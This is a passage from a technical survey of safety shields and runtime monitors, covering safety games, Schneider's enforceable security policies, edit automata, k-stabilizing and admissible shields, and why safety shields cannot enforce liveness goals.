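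A sensible strategy would be to wait for the other robot to pass and then go through the middle. The tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits until the other robot has gone up, then drives into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that cell, which violates the assumption, so the controlled robot wins the game without doing its task. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage, with the same result.

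Majumdar and colleagues therefore require that the environment still be able to meet its recurring assumptions after every finite history. No temporal-logic formula of the usual kind can express this requirement, because it depends on what could still happen, not only on what does happen. Their algorithm enforces the requirement while solving the game and finds the sensible strategy for the maze, with the same quadratic bound on running time.

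A shield that enforces only safety properties has no goal to reach by such tricks, but it can permit them. Suppose an engineer builds the tank's abstraction from the logs of a careful operator who never switched the valve on above 90 litres, and the abstraction rules out traces in which the valve is switched on above that level. Switching it on at 96 litres then leads to the paradise state, so the shield permits it, and the real tank can overflow.

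The mistake is to let the abstraction restrict the agent's actions as well as the environment's labels. An engineer can search for it by listing every action that leads directly to the paradise state after a label the abstraction allows. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposes a similar check for specifications in general, which finds the positions from which the system can falsify the specification's safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe another check, which swaps the players' roles and tests whether the environment can keep its assumptions whatever the system does. This check is quite strict, and the maze fails it even though the maze's assumption is reasonable for two robots that don't obstruct each other.

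### Certifying that a network can be defended

In computer security, the opponent does have a purpose. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses the safety game to certify whether a network can be defended before anyone trains or deploys an agent. It calls a network defensible if the initial state is winning.

The network has five computers: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. The attacker can spread from one machine to its neighbours or destroy machines it has compromised. The defender can detect, isolate and repair. The database and the backup must never be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and at least three machines must stay in operation.

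A separate automaton limits the attacker to two attempts at destruction. The algorithm deletes the attacker's forbidden moves while computing the attractor. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that such limits never shrink the winning region, since deleting an environment move only removes ways of reaching the unsafe states.

They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the winning region, and measured the average share of machines that stayed clean. The game has 150,000 states, of which 50,000 don't already break the rule.

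| Network | Winning states | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more connections | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destruction | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| Direct link from gateway to workstation removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

All five networks can be defended. The network with many more connections and the one without the direct link have nearly the same number of winning states, but their shares of clean machines differ almost fourfold. Extra connections let an attack spread faster without making defence impossible, and the certificate shows only whether a defence exists.

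The percentages depend on how well the two agents learned, so they guarantee nothing about a better attacker, whereas the certificate covers better attackers within the model. But a model that lists the status of every machine becomes five times larger with each machine added, and five machines is a very small network.

### When the worst case is the right standard

A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities and holds over any length of time. By contrast, if the probability of an accident is one in a million per step, an agent that takes ten steps per second has about a 58% chance of at least one accident in a day.

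Estimated risks also depend on how events are related. The drone's estimated risk of $10^{-16}$ in column 3 assumes that gusts are independent. If each gust is followed by another with a probability of 90%, as might happen in a storm, the risk rises to about 0.5%. The winning region stays the same because the game does not assume independence. An intelligent attacker is a more extreme case, since it will look for the sequence to which a probabilistic model assigns negligible probability.

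One argument against treating the environment as an opponent is that many systems have no worst-case guarantee. Sensors and motors, for example, occasionally fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls it too optimistic to ignore these failures and too pessimistic to assume they always happen, so it recommends modeling them with probabilities. Bloem and colleagues make a similar point about their flight control system, which may be able to handle far more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once, which is possible but very unlikely.

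They also object that standard synthesis lets the controller do anything in a losing state, which is one where the environment can force a violation. In the windy grid this would be absurd, because a drone in column 3 can almost certainly reach the shelter. They discuss work by Faella on strategies that win wherever a win can be guaranteed, and elsewhere choose actions that succeed if the environment cooperates. They also suggest using a Markov decision process to choose actions in losing states, or to choose among the several actions that a winning strategy allows. For the drone this would mean flying west from every column, and the engineer could still use the game to identify the two columns from which no wind can make it crash.

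## Which rules any run-time monitor can enforce

In the windy grid, most cells were losing because the wind in the model was too strong. A rule can also be unenforceable because of the monitor's own limits. Computer security researchers worked out these limits for ordinary programs years before anyone attached a shield to a learning agent.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system security kernels work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far, but it cannot analyse the code or predict what the program will do next.

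Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Since the monitor checks a single run of the program, whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. This excludes rules about information leaks, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs. The program may also stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a run break the rule temporarily, even if later steps would correct it. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

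Schneider describes the monitor with a security automaton, which is like a safety automaton but has no transition for a forbidden step. When the automaton cannot move, the monitor halts the program. An automaton with two states can enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Only the state before the first read has a transition for sending.

Another of Schneider's automata requires that once a customer has paid, the seller's next action is to provide the service. The seller can still keep the money by doing nothing, and a monitor that can only halt the seller cannot prevent this, because halting also leaves the customer without the service.

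There are even safety properties that a run-time monitor cannot enforce. Suppose no user may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. Every violation is visible after a finite time, but halting the program cannot prevent one, because time keeps passing. If the limit is ten program steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps. However, a shield has to let the program continue, and Schneider points out that a monitor with this constraint cannot enforce the step limit either.

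### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that halts every program immediately is safe but useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore ask for two things. A monitor is sound if its output always obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves every run that already obeys the rule unchanged, or replaces it only with an equivalent one. If the program attempts the run $\sigma$, the monitor outputs $\tau$, and $\hat P$ stands for the rule, the strict version of the two demands is

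$$\hat P(\tau) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \tau = \sigma.$$

These demands resemble a shield's safety and minimal interference, but transparency is stricter than minimal interference because it depends on how a run actually turns out. A transparent monitor would have to let an agent open the tank's valve at 95 litres whenever a long shower was about to prevent the overflow.

### Holding actions back

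More powerful monitors can change what a program does without stopping it. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) defines three kinds. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions. An insertion automaton can add actions, such as releasing a resource that the program failed to release. An edit automaton can do both.

Their main example is a market in which an agent that takes $n$ apples must pay for $n$ apples, either before or after taking them. The edit automaton holds back whichever action comes first until the agent attempts the other.

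| The agent attempts | The monitor outputs | Held back afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| pay for 3 | nothing | payment for 3 |
| browse | browse | payment for 3 |
| take 3 | take 3, pay for 3 | nothing |
| take 2 | nothing | taking 2 |
| browse | a warning | nothing, as the deal is off |

The market rule is not a safety property if finite runs count too, as they must for programs that can stop. A run that ends after "pay for 3" breaks the rule, but the longer run "pay for 3, take 3" obeys it. To be sound, a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the payment, which would block every valid purchase that begins with a payment.

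The automaton in the table is sound but not strictly transparent, because it moves the payment after the browsing and the apples. Ligatti and colleagues avoid this with a general construction. Their monitor holds back every action, including the browsing, until the whole run so far obeys the rule, then releases the actions in their original order. Meanwhile, it simulates their effects for the program, much as a database does for an unfinished transaction.

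This construction works for any infinite renewal property that a computer can check on finite runs and that the empty run satisfies. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do:

$$\hat P(\sigma) \iff \{\sigma' \mid \sigma' \text{ is a finite beginning of } \sigma \text{ and } \hat P(\sigma')\} \text{ is infinite.}$$

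If a run obeys the rule, the monitor empties its buffer again and again, so it eventually outputs every action. If an infinite run breaks the rule, there is a last point at which the run so far obeyed it. The monitor outputs everything up to that point and holds back the rest forever.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding back all actions until the audit arrives. If it never arrives, the monitor outputs nothing, and the empty run obeys the rule even though no audit took place.

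Buffering also has practical limits. A monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply to continue, and it can't insert a signed message without the signer's key.

Bauer and colleagues also considered monitors without a buffer, which must pass on each action of a valid run before reading the next one. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even with full editing powers, so it has no advantage over a monitor that can only halt the program. It can enforce more if the possible runs are restricted in advance. For instance, if every program signals that it is about to exit, the monitor can insert the missing actions before it does.

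### The boundary for buffering monitors

In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) look for the limit on which rules a sound and transparent monitor with finite but unbounded memory can enforce. They require the monitor to output the longest valid beginning of any run that breaks the rule, so a rule can be enforced only if every infinite run that breaks it has a longest valid beginning.

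A buffering monitor fails to enforce the rule that, from some point on, a program performs only action $a$, where a finite run counts as valid if it ends in $a$. The run $abababab\dots$ breaks this rule, but a valid beginning ends at every $a$, so there is no longest one. The monitor would release its contents at each $a$ and so output the entire forbidden run. To avoid this, it would need a way to detect that no more $b$s are coming.

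Falcone and colleagues conclude that the enforceable rules are exactly the response properties. An infinite run satisfies a response property when infinitely many of its finite prefixes pass a given test. This class is close to infinite renewal, and a program can check whether a rule belongs to it by analyzing the rule's automaton.

Their criterion is slightly too broad, though, because it tests only runs that break the rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and a finite run is valid only if all files are closed. A program could alternate between two files forever, always opening one before closing the other. This infinite run obeys the rule, but at least one file is always open after the start, so a buffering monitor would never output anything. Ligatti and colleagues use this example to show that the rule is not an infinite renewal property. Yet the rule meets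 the criterion, because a run that leaves a file open forever has a longest valid beginning. Falcone and colleagues' definition of response properties correctly excludes the rule.

### Events a monitor can observe but not prevent

These results on editing and buffering assume that the monitor can stop every action. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues return to halting monitors and drop this assumption. They distinguish controllable events, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Supervisory control had long used a similar distinction.

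Two of their rules show the difference this makes:

- After a failed login attempt, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops before then.

Both rules are safety properties in the usual sense, but the monitor can enforce only the login rule. A violation of that rule happens at a login, which the monitor can prevent. The delivery rule is violated if the clock ticks four times after a request without a delivery. After three ticks, a delivery could still satisfy the rule, so there is no reason to halt the system yet, and the monitor can't prevent the fourth tick.

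A monitor that refused all requests would be sound but not transparent, because it would block requests that the system was about to answer in time.

Basin and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let $U$ be the set of runs that can occur and $O$ the set of events that the monitor can observe but not prevent. A rule is $(U,O)$-safe if every run in $U$ that breaks it has a finite beginning that does not end with an event in $O$ and has no continuation in $U$ that obeys the rule. This means that a controllable event must make the violation unavoidable. They prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is $(U,O)$-safe, the empty run obeys it, and a computer can decide which finite runs in $U$ still have a valid continuation.

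Checking the condition is PSPACE-complete when the rule is a finite automaton or a temporal-logic formula, and EXPSPACE-complete when the formula has numerical time limits. It is undecidable for pushdown automata, which have unlimited memory in the form of a stack.

### Where shields fit in

A shield cannot use halting or delay, the two main tools of these monitors. Bloem and colleagues also rule out inserting or deleting time steps for their circuits. The same constraints apply to the tank. Its valve is either open or closed in every second, so withholding the command "open" until more is known amounts to closing the valve.

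What a shield has instead is control over the agent's action at every step, though not over the environment's response.

| Monitor | Means of enforcement | Rules it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Security automaton | halts the program before any action | safety properties |
| Edit automaton | drops, inserts and holds back actions | infinite renewal properties and a few special cases |
| Halting monitor of Basin and colleagues | halts the system, but only before controllable events | $(U,O)$-safe properties |
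| Shield | restricts or replaces the agent's action in each step | safety properties for which the agent can win the game |

All but the shield's row leave out the conditions about computability and the empty run.

A rule that is easy to enforce by halting may have no shield. Suppose a server can answer one request per step, two clients can send requests in the same step, and no step may end with an unanswered request. If both clients send requests at once, a halting monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the server before the step ends. A shield has to let the step finish, which leaves one request unanswered, so the environment wins the game in one round.

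If the server may take one extra step, a shield exists. It makes the server answer the older request first, so at most one request is open after each step, and that request is always new. With a third client, the environment wins again by having all three ask at once. All three versions of the rule are safety properties, and a halting monitor can enforce each of them. Whether a shield can enforce them depends on the number of clients and what they may do, which the abstraction specifies.

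To enforce a safety property by halting, a monitor only has to recognise that the next step would complete a violation. A shield needs an answer to every label, and each answer must leave it able to answer the next one:

$$\forall l_0\, \exists a_0\, \forall l_1\, \exists a_1\, \forall l_2\, \exists a_2 \dots \text{ such that the trace stays safe.}$$

The question is a game because it alternates between "for every label" and "there is an action". The operator $\mathrm{CPre}$ handles one pair of quantifiers per round, and the winning region is the set of states that remain after all rounds.

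The alternation also affects computational complexity. Basin and colleagues cite work by Ehlers and Finkbeiner on a notion of safety for systems with inputs and outputs. Deciding whether a rule is safe in that sense is EXPTIME-complete for automata and 2EXPTIME-complete for temporal-logic formulas, compared with PSPACE-complete for halting monitors. An engineer who already has a deterministic safety automaton and an abstraction avoids most of this computation, because solving the resulting game takes linear time.

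Shields can also enforce rules that halting monitors can't. If the agent is always able to deliver, a shield can enforce the delivery rule without stopping the clock, by forcing a delivery before the fourth tick.

Halting monitors are easier to combine than shields. Schneider notes that an engineer can write a separate monitor for each rule and run them together to enforce all the rules. Separate shields, however, can contradict each other. Suppose one shield for the tank enforces only the limits on the water level, and another enforces only the three-second rule. Both let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, but if the level then reaches 99, the level shield permits only "close" and the valve shield only "open", so the agent has no action left. An engineer therefore has to combine the rules before solving the game.

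## Recovering after an error: k-stabilizing and admissible shields

Unlike a monitor that halts a program, a shield must keep running after each correction. The system it corrected must also keep running, and it may have no information about the change. In the hardware setting of 2015, the system normally had no such information. The traffic-light controller of Bloem and colleagues, for example, computes each output from its inputs and its own memory, and it receives no signal when the shield changes an output. A single error can therefore leave the controller and the real lights out of step for a long time.

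The 2015 shield has no model of the environment or the controller. It must therefore allow for any input at any time, and it must work with every controller, since the controller may be too complex to analyse or may come from another company. The shield reads the controller's input and output, and in the same time step passes the output on or replaces it. It may replace an output only if passing it on would leave the shield unable to rule out a violation.

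Bloem and colleagues also want the shield to hand control back quickly. A traffic-light controller does many things the safety rule doesn't require, such as keeping queues short, and each time the shield changes the controller's output, it may disrupt some of them.

### The traffic light after an error

"gr" means the highway light is green and the farm road light is red, "rg" means the reverse, "gg" means both are green, and "rr" means both are red. The rule forbids gg and requires rr when an emergency vehicle approaches and between gr and rg.

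Suppose the farm road has green, there is no emergency, and the controller outputs gg. The shield can replace this with rg or rr. If it chooses rg and the controller's next output is gr, the shield has to deviate again, because the highway is not allowed to turn green directly after the farm road. If it chooses rr, it can pass gr on, and the deviation lasts one step instead of two.

The shield also needs a rule for judging the controller's later outputs. It treats the faulty gg as a replacement for a legal output, which could have been either rg or rr, so it tracks both resulting states, "farm road green" (F) and "both red" (B). If the next output is gr, which is legal from B but not from F, the shield drops F. It counts a second error only when an output is illegal from every state it is tracking. Bloem and colleagues call this "innocent until proved guilty".

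The table gives the tracked states after each output when there is no emergency, with H for "highway green".

| Tracked before | gg | gr | rg | rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | error: H, B | H | error: H, B | B |
| F | error: F, B | error: F, B | F | B |
| B | error: H, F, B | H | F | B |
| H, B | error: H, F, B | H | F | B |
| F, B | error: H, F, B | H | F | B |
| H, F, B | error: H, F, B | H | F | B |

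In an emergency, rr is the only legal output, so any other output is an error. After such an error, B is the only state left to track, so an error can also remove uncertainty.

Bloem and colleagues tested the finished shield on a textbook controller with two planted bugs. The first made the controller switch directly from rg to gr in rare cases. The shield output rr for one step and then passed on the controller's next gr. The second bug left the farm road green during an emergency, and the shield turned it red.

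### Building a k-stabilizing shield

A $k$-stabilizing shield deviates for at most $k$ consecutive steps, starting with the step of the error. The algorithm first solves the safety automaton as a game to find its winning region $W$. An output that leaves $W$ counts as an error even if no violation has happened yet.

Three components then run side by side. The violation monitor follows the controller's original outputs. Its state is a pair $(T,c)$, where $T$ is the set of tracked automaton states and $c$ is a counter from 0 to $k$. When the input is $x$ and the controller outputs $y$, the monitor computes

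$$T' = \{\, \delta(q,(x,y)) \mid q \in T \,\} \cap W.$$

If $T'$ is not empty, some tracked state explains the output. The monitor moves to $T'$ and lowers the counter by one, unless it is already 0. If $T'$ is empty, the output is an error, and the monitor moves to all the states that a legal output could have led to,

$$\{\, \delta(q,(x,y')) \mid q \in T,\; y' \text{ any output} \,\} \cap W,$$

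and sets the counter to $k$. This is a subset construction, the standard technique for following several possible runs of an automaton at once.

The second component, the deviation monitor, has two states and records whether the shield changed the last output. The third is a copy of the safety automaton that reads the shield's outputs instead of the controller's.

Together they form a safety game. In each round, the environment picks both the input and the controller's output, since the controller may do anything, and the shield picks the final output. The shield loses if the copy of the safety automaton leaves its safe states, or if the shield deviates in a step that leaves the counter at 0. The algorithm starts with $k=1$ and raises $k$ one at a time until the shield can win.

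If a second error occurs while the counter is above 1, the monitor enters a fail-safe state and stays there. The shield still enforces the safety rule from then on, but it no longer has to keep its deviations short.

An engineer who has already proved that the controller obeys some of the rules can add them as assumptions, which may make the shield smaller. If the automaton for the rules to enforce has $|R|$ states and the one for the assumed rules has $|V|$, synthesis takes time

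$$O\big(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\big).$$

The factor $2^{2|R|}$ arises because there can be $2^{|R|}$ tracked sets, and the number of transitions in the game is at most the square of the number of states. The bound does not depend on the controller's size, which is the method's main advantage. It is loose for simple rules. The traffic-light automaton has four states, counting the error state, so it has 16 subsets, but only the six in the table occur.

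### Synthesis times

Bloem and colleagues also tried their prototype on rules for an arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared bus. The rules come from AMBA, a bus standard from the chip designer ARM.

| AMBA rules | Automaton states | Output signals | Smallest $k$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
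| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | not found | over an hour |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | not found | over an hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | not found | over an hour |

The number of automaton states does not reliably predict synthesis time. Two of the rule sets have 12 states, but one took a tenth of a second and the other ran for more than an hour. The slower one has seven output signals instead of three, and each extra signal doubles the number of outputs that the controller and the shield can each choose from. Bloem and colleagues expect the critical rules of a real system to be few and simple enough that this growth will not matter.

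Under Rule 3, no other access may start until a locked burst of four transfers ends. In one test, a buggy arbiter counted a transfer too early and started its next burst one step too soon. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter then waited for the new burst to finish as if it had begun. Starting nothing is legal on an idle bus, so the shield's and the arbiter's outputs agreed again after one step, although the arbiter's internal state stayed wrong for longer.

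The prototype also handled rules with deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline in steps | Automaton states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ happens in time | 256 | 259 | 33 s |
| $q$ never happens, or $q$ and then $p$ happen in time | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s |
| the same | 256 | 259 | 34 s |
| after $q$, $p$ happens in time and $r$ stays false until then | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s |
| the same | 14 | 16 | 38 s |
| the same | 16 | 18 | 377 s |

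A long deadline is practical under the first two rules. Under the last, extending the deadline by two steps multiplies the time by seven to ten, even though the automaton grows by only two states. In the longer journal paper *Shield synthesis*, Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) attribute the difference to the tracked sets, which stay small after an error for some rules and become large for others.

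### When no bound on recovery exists

Raising $k$ step by step doesn't always work, because for some rules no $k$ is large enough. Bloem and colleagues give a small example with two output signals, $o_1$ and $o_2$. The controller must either output $o_1$ without $o_2$ at every step or keep $o_1$ off at every step, so it has to pick one of these two modes at the start and stay in it.

Suppose the controller's first output turns both signals on, which fits neither mode. The shield has to replace it with an output from one of the modes, which commits the shield to that mode forever. If the controller then continues in the other mode, the shield has to replace every later output, even though each is legal by itself, so a single error causes endless deviation. A controller can easily obey the rule, so an engineer would not discover this problem by checking whether the rule is realizable.

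To detect such cases, the algorithm replaces the safety game with a Büchi game, in which the shield must visit certain states infinitely often. A three-valued marker that tracks whether a recovery is in progress replaces the counter up to $k$, and the shield gets an extra output to signal that the recovery is about to end. The shield wins if it follows the rule, deviates only during recoveries, and is outside a recovery infinitely often.

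If the shield can win this game, it can do so with a finite bound $k$ on the length of every recovery. The winning condition alone would also allow recoveries that last 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on without limit. But a shield would need unlimited memory to behave like that, and Büchi games always have winning strategies that depend only on the current game state. Under such a strategy, a recovery that passed through the same game state twice could repeat the loop forever, so no recovery can last longer than the number of game states. The number of iterations the solver needed gives the actual $k$. If the shield cannot win, no finite $k$ exists.

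Könighofer and colleagues build on this version with a simpler marker and obtain the smallest possible $k$ directly. However, the worst-case bound is higher, on the order of $|Q|^3 \cdot 2^{3|Q|}$ for a rule automaton with $|Q|$ states, because Büchi games are harder to solve than safety games.

### Admissible shields

If no bound can be guaranteed, the shield can still choose corrections that make a quick recovery possible. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer et al., 2016) defines admissible shields for this purpose. Wherever some $k$ can be guaranteed, an admissible shield guarantees the smallest one. Everywhere else, it chooses the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the inputs and the controller's outputs were favourable.

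The term "admissible" comes from game theory and describes a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it recovers at least as fast from every state and against every behaviour of the other player, and strictly faster in at least one case. To compute an admissible strategy, the algorithm first solves the Büchi game and fixes the winning strategy in all states where the shield can force a recovery. It then solves the game again, letting the shield also choose the inputs and the controller's outputs, to find the best cooperative move for each remaining state.

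In the two-mode example, an admissible shield picks one mode, which works if the controller is in that mode. No shield can do better there. Cooperation is much more likely in other systems, including the one that led Humphrey and colleagues to the idea.

Their case study is a surveillance drone. A human operator gives orders such as "monitor location 12", planning software turns them into waypoints, and a shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot. The map has 15 waypoints and there are six rules:

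- The drone flies only between connected waypoints.
- It doesn't stay where radio contact is unreliable.
- It leaves a restricted zone within 2 steps.
- It visits the path of a possible adversary at most once in any 3 steps.
- When a ground sensor reports a target, it visits a suitable waypoint within 7 steps.
- When its battery is low, it lands within 10 steps.

Suppose the planner tells the drone to stay too long at location 12, which is inside the restricted zone. The shield sends the drone to 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12, so when the operator asks for location 13, the planner sends waypoint 13. No direct route leads there from 15, so the shield diverts the drone to 14. If the operator then asks to return to 12, the drone cannot get there directly from 14 either, and the shield sends it back to 15. Some series of orders can therefore keep the drone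 from ever reaching the location the planner assumes, so no $k$-stabilizing shield exists.

The operator isn't trying to prevent a recovery, though. If the planner keeps the drone waiting at waypoint 13 for a few steps, an admissible shield uses the time to catch up. With all 15 waypoints, synthesis took between 12 and 690 seconds, depending on the rules. The battery rule combined with the rule about connected waypoints took the longest. With full cooperation, the fastest recovery took 5 to 7 steps. None of the tested combinations included all six rules.

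The 2017 paper uses a preemptive shield for the same mission, so the operator sees only the safe waypoints. The operator's plan therefore cannot diverge from what the drone does, and no recovery is needed. Synthesis for the same ten rule combinations took between 0.01 and 12.5 seconds. A faster processor explains part of the difference, but it can hardly account for the drop from 690 seconds to 1.6 for the battery rule. The shield also computes a smallest set of rules that is enough to make a waypoint unsafe, to show the operator why it is unsafe.

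Könighofer and colleagues also returned to the three AMBA cases that had run for over an hour. They report that none of the three has a $k$-stabilizing shield, and that admissible shields took 45, 98 and 432 seconds. *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (Wu, Zeng and Wang, 2016) contradicts this for one of the cases, rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, listing a $k$-stabilizing shield with 101 states, found after 3,993 seconds. Wang co-wrote both papers, and neither explains the discrepancy.

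### Errors in quick succession

The 2015 shield's fail-safe state is based on the assumption that errors are rare. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a controller makes two errors in a row and then produces four legal outputs. By then the shield has entered its fail-safe state, so it replaces all four with the same fixed value, and it is allowed to do so forever. An arbiter that behaved this way would refuse every request from then on, which would be safe but would make it useless.

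The burst-error shield has no fail-safe state. If another error occurs during a recovery, it extends the set of states it tracks and continues. In tests on 27 rule sets, the burst-error shields handled all 27, while the $k$-stabilizing shields for 14 of them needed at least one more step before they could cope with another error.

Shield size and synthesis time vary greatly between rules. For the rule that $p$ must happen within 512 steps, the new shield has the same 515 states as the old one, and an improved solver found it in 54 seconds instead of 509. For the last rule in the table of deadlines, with a deadline of 12, the shield grew from 753 states to 27,338 and the time from 6 seconds to almost 24 minutes. Könighofer and colleagues also saw the time increase under that rule, from 5.4 to 168 seconds, when they removed the fail-safe state from their own shields. On the AMBA rules, however,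 the fail-safe state saved too little time to be worth having.

Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, compared how often several existing kinds of shield change a controller's output. The shields enforced the rule that after each signal $r$, $p$ must hold until $q$ occurs, and $q$ must occur within five steps. They fed the shields random inputs and random controller outputs, and computed how often each shield would leave the output unchanged in the long run.

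| Shield | Outputs left unchanged |
|---|---|
| Must only obey the rule | 25% |
| $k$-stabilizing, $k=3$ | 60% |
| $k$-stabilizing, $k=1$ | 71% |
| Any of these, also minimizing deviation at each step | 83% |
| Any of these, also minimizing expected deviation over 10 further steps | 86% |

Once the shield minimized its deviations, the synthesis produced exactly the same shield whichever formal limit it had to respect. This result is for a single rule, and Pandya and Wakankar note that it need not hold in general. It does suggest that a bound $k$ is mostly useful as a worst-case guarantee, and that a shield that merely respects it can still interfere far more than necessary.

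Their tool was also much faster. For the deadline rule that took Wu and colleagues almost 24 minutes, it built a shield in 0.009 seconds, with 14 states, as many as the rule automaton has. The tools ran on different computers, but the main reason is probably that this shield doesn't track which correct outputs the controller's faulty ones replaced. It tracks only its own corrected outputs and picks the legal output closest to the controller's.

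### Shielding an agent that errs often

A post-posed shield for a learning agent also works without tracked sets. It keeps a single game state and updates it with the executed action, which is enough because the agent observes the environment again before choosing its next action. If the shield keeps the water tank's valve closed at label 95, the agent sees the closed valve one second later and can decide from there. A controller that starts a 20-second timer whenever it sends "open" would have the traffic light's problem. So would an agent that follows a precomputed plan, or one whose memory stores the actions it proposed instead of those the shield executed.

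A bound on recovery is of little use during training, because an agent that explores at random may propose unsafe actions many steps in a row, and each of them is a new error. A shield of the 2015 type would soon enter its fail-safe state and might then ignore the agent's choices. The agent would be safe, but it could learn nothing about actions that never take effect. The tracked sets also lose their justification, because they rely on the assumption that each faulty output was produced in place of a legal one, which is not true of random actions.

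Replacing an unsafe action with the most similar safe one, as is usually advised, can lead to further interventions. In the traffic light example, when the controller outputs gg while the farm road has green, the most similar legal output is rg, which changes one light, whereas rr changes two. But rg may force the shield to intervene again at the next step, while rr never does unless the controller makes another error. The same applies to learning agents, so an engineer who wants few interventions over a whole run should compare substitutes by what the agent can do after them, as the shields with a 10-step horizon do.

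## Why these shields do not make the agent reach its goal

An agent can obey a safety rule by doing nothing. Suppose a robot on a charger has to fetch parts from a shelf ten cells down a corridor. A safety shield can keep it from hitting anyone on the way, but lets it stay on the charger forever. If the robot earns its reward at the shelf, it will probably learn to go there. But if the reward is for something else, or the trained policy gets stuck, an engineer would want the shield to guarantee that the robot reaches the shelf as well as keep it safe.

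### Splitting a rule into safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They call $P$ a liveness property if every finite trace $\alpha$ has an infinite continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ satisfies $P$.

One of their examples is "until". The rule that the robot stays off the stairs until it reaches the shelf splits into

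$$(\neg\text{stairs}\;W\;\text{shelf}) \;\land\; F\,\text{shelf}.$$

The first part, with the weak until $W$, is a safety property, and the second is a liveness property.

In general, let $P_{\text{safe}}$ contain all traces that have no bad prefix for $P$, and let $P_{\text{live}}$ contain all traces that either satisfy $P$ or have a bad prefix. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it satisfies $P$. $P_{\text{live}}$ is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in it. If the finite trace is a bad prefix, all its continuations are in $P_{\text{live}}$. Otherwise, some continuation satisfies $P$ and is therefore in $P_{\text{live}}$.

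A classical shield enforces only $P_{\text{safe}}$. If the goal of reaching the shelf is added to the game, an algorithm can compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the robot can force a visit to the shelf. The shield can then keep the robot in that region. This would be enough to win a safety game, but it does not guarantee that the robot reaches the shelf, because a robot that never leaves its charger stays in the winning region forever.

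### No moment at which the shield has to act

A robot that has spent a million steps on its charger could still leave on the next step. A shield that forces it to leave may be intervening just before the robot would have left on its own.

Bloem and colleagues' 2015 framework makes this conflict precise. It covers arbitrary rules, although their construction handles only safety properties. They prove that an optimal shield cannot change an output while some continuation of the trace so far would obey the rule. Under a liveness rule such a continuation always exists, so an optimal shield would never change anything. But if the controller then waits forever, the combined system breaks the rule. So no shield can meet both demands for any liveness rule that a controller might break.

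The minimal-interference proof of Alshiekh and colleagues also doesn't extend to "eventually" properties. It requires a number $n$ such that the environment can force a violation within $n$ rounds of the blocked action, and no such $n$ exists for these properties. Edit automata can enforce some liveness rules by holding actions back, but a shield can't do this because it has to output an action in every step.

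### No most permissive strategy

For every number $n$, the strategy "wait $n$ steps, then go" gets the robot to the shelf. A maximally permissive strategy would have to allow every move that any of these strategies allows. After $k$ steps of waiting, it would have to allow one more, because the strategy that waits $k+1$ steps does. It would therefore allow the robot to wait forever, so it would not be a winning strategy.

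A shield that does enforce the visit must therefore stop the agent from waiting at some point. An engineer has to choose that point and could always have allowed one more step, whereas with a safety rule the game determines which actions to block.

One option is to require only that the shield allow everything the memoryless winning strategies allow. Bernet and colleagues prove that a winning strategy this permissive always exists and that, by the bounds then known, finding it takes no longer than finding the winning states. In a static building, a memoryless strategy that reaches the shelf never visits the same cell twice, because if it did, it would circle forever. The shield would therefore have to allow every route to the shelf that doesn't repeat a cell, but it would not have to allow any waiting.

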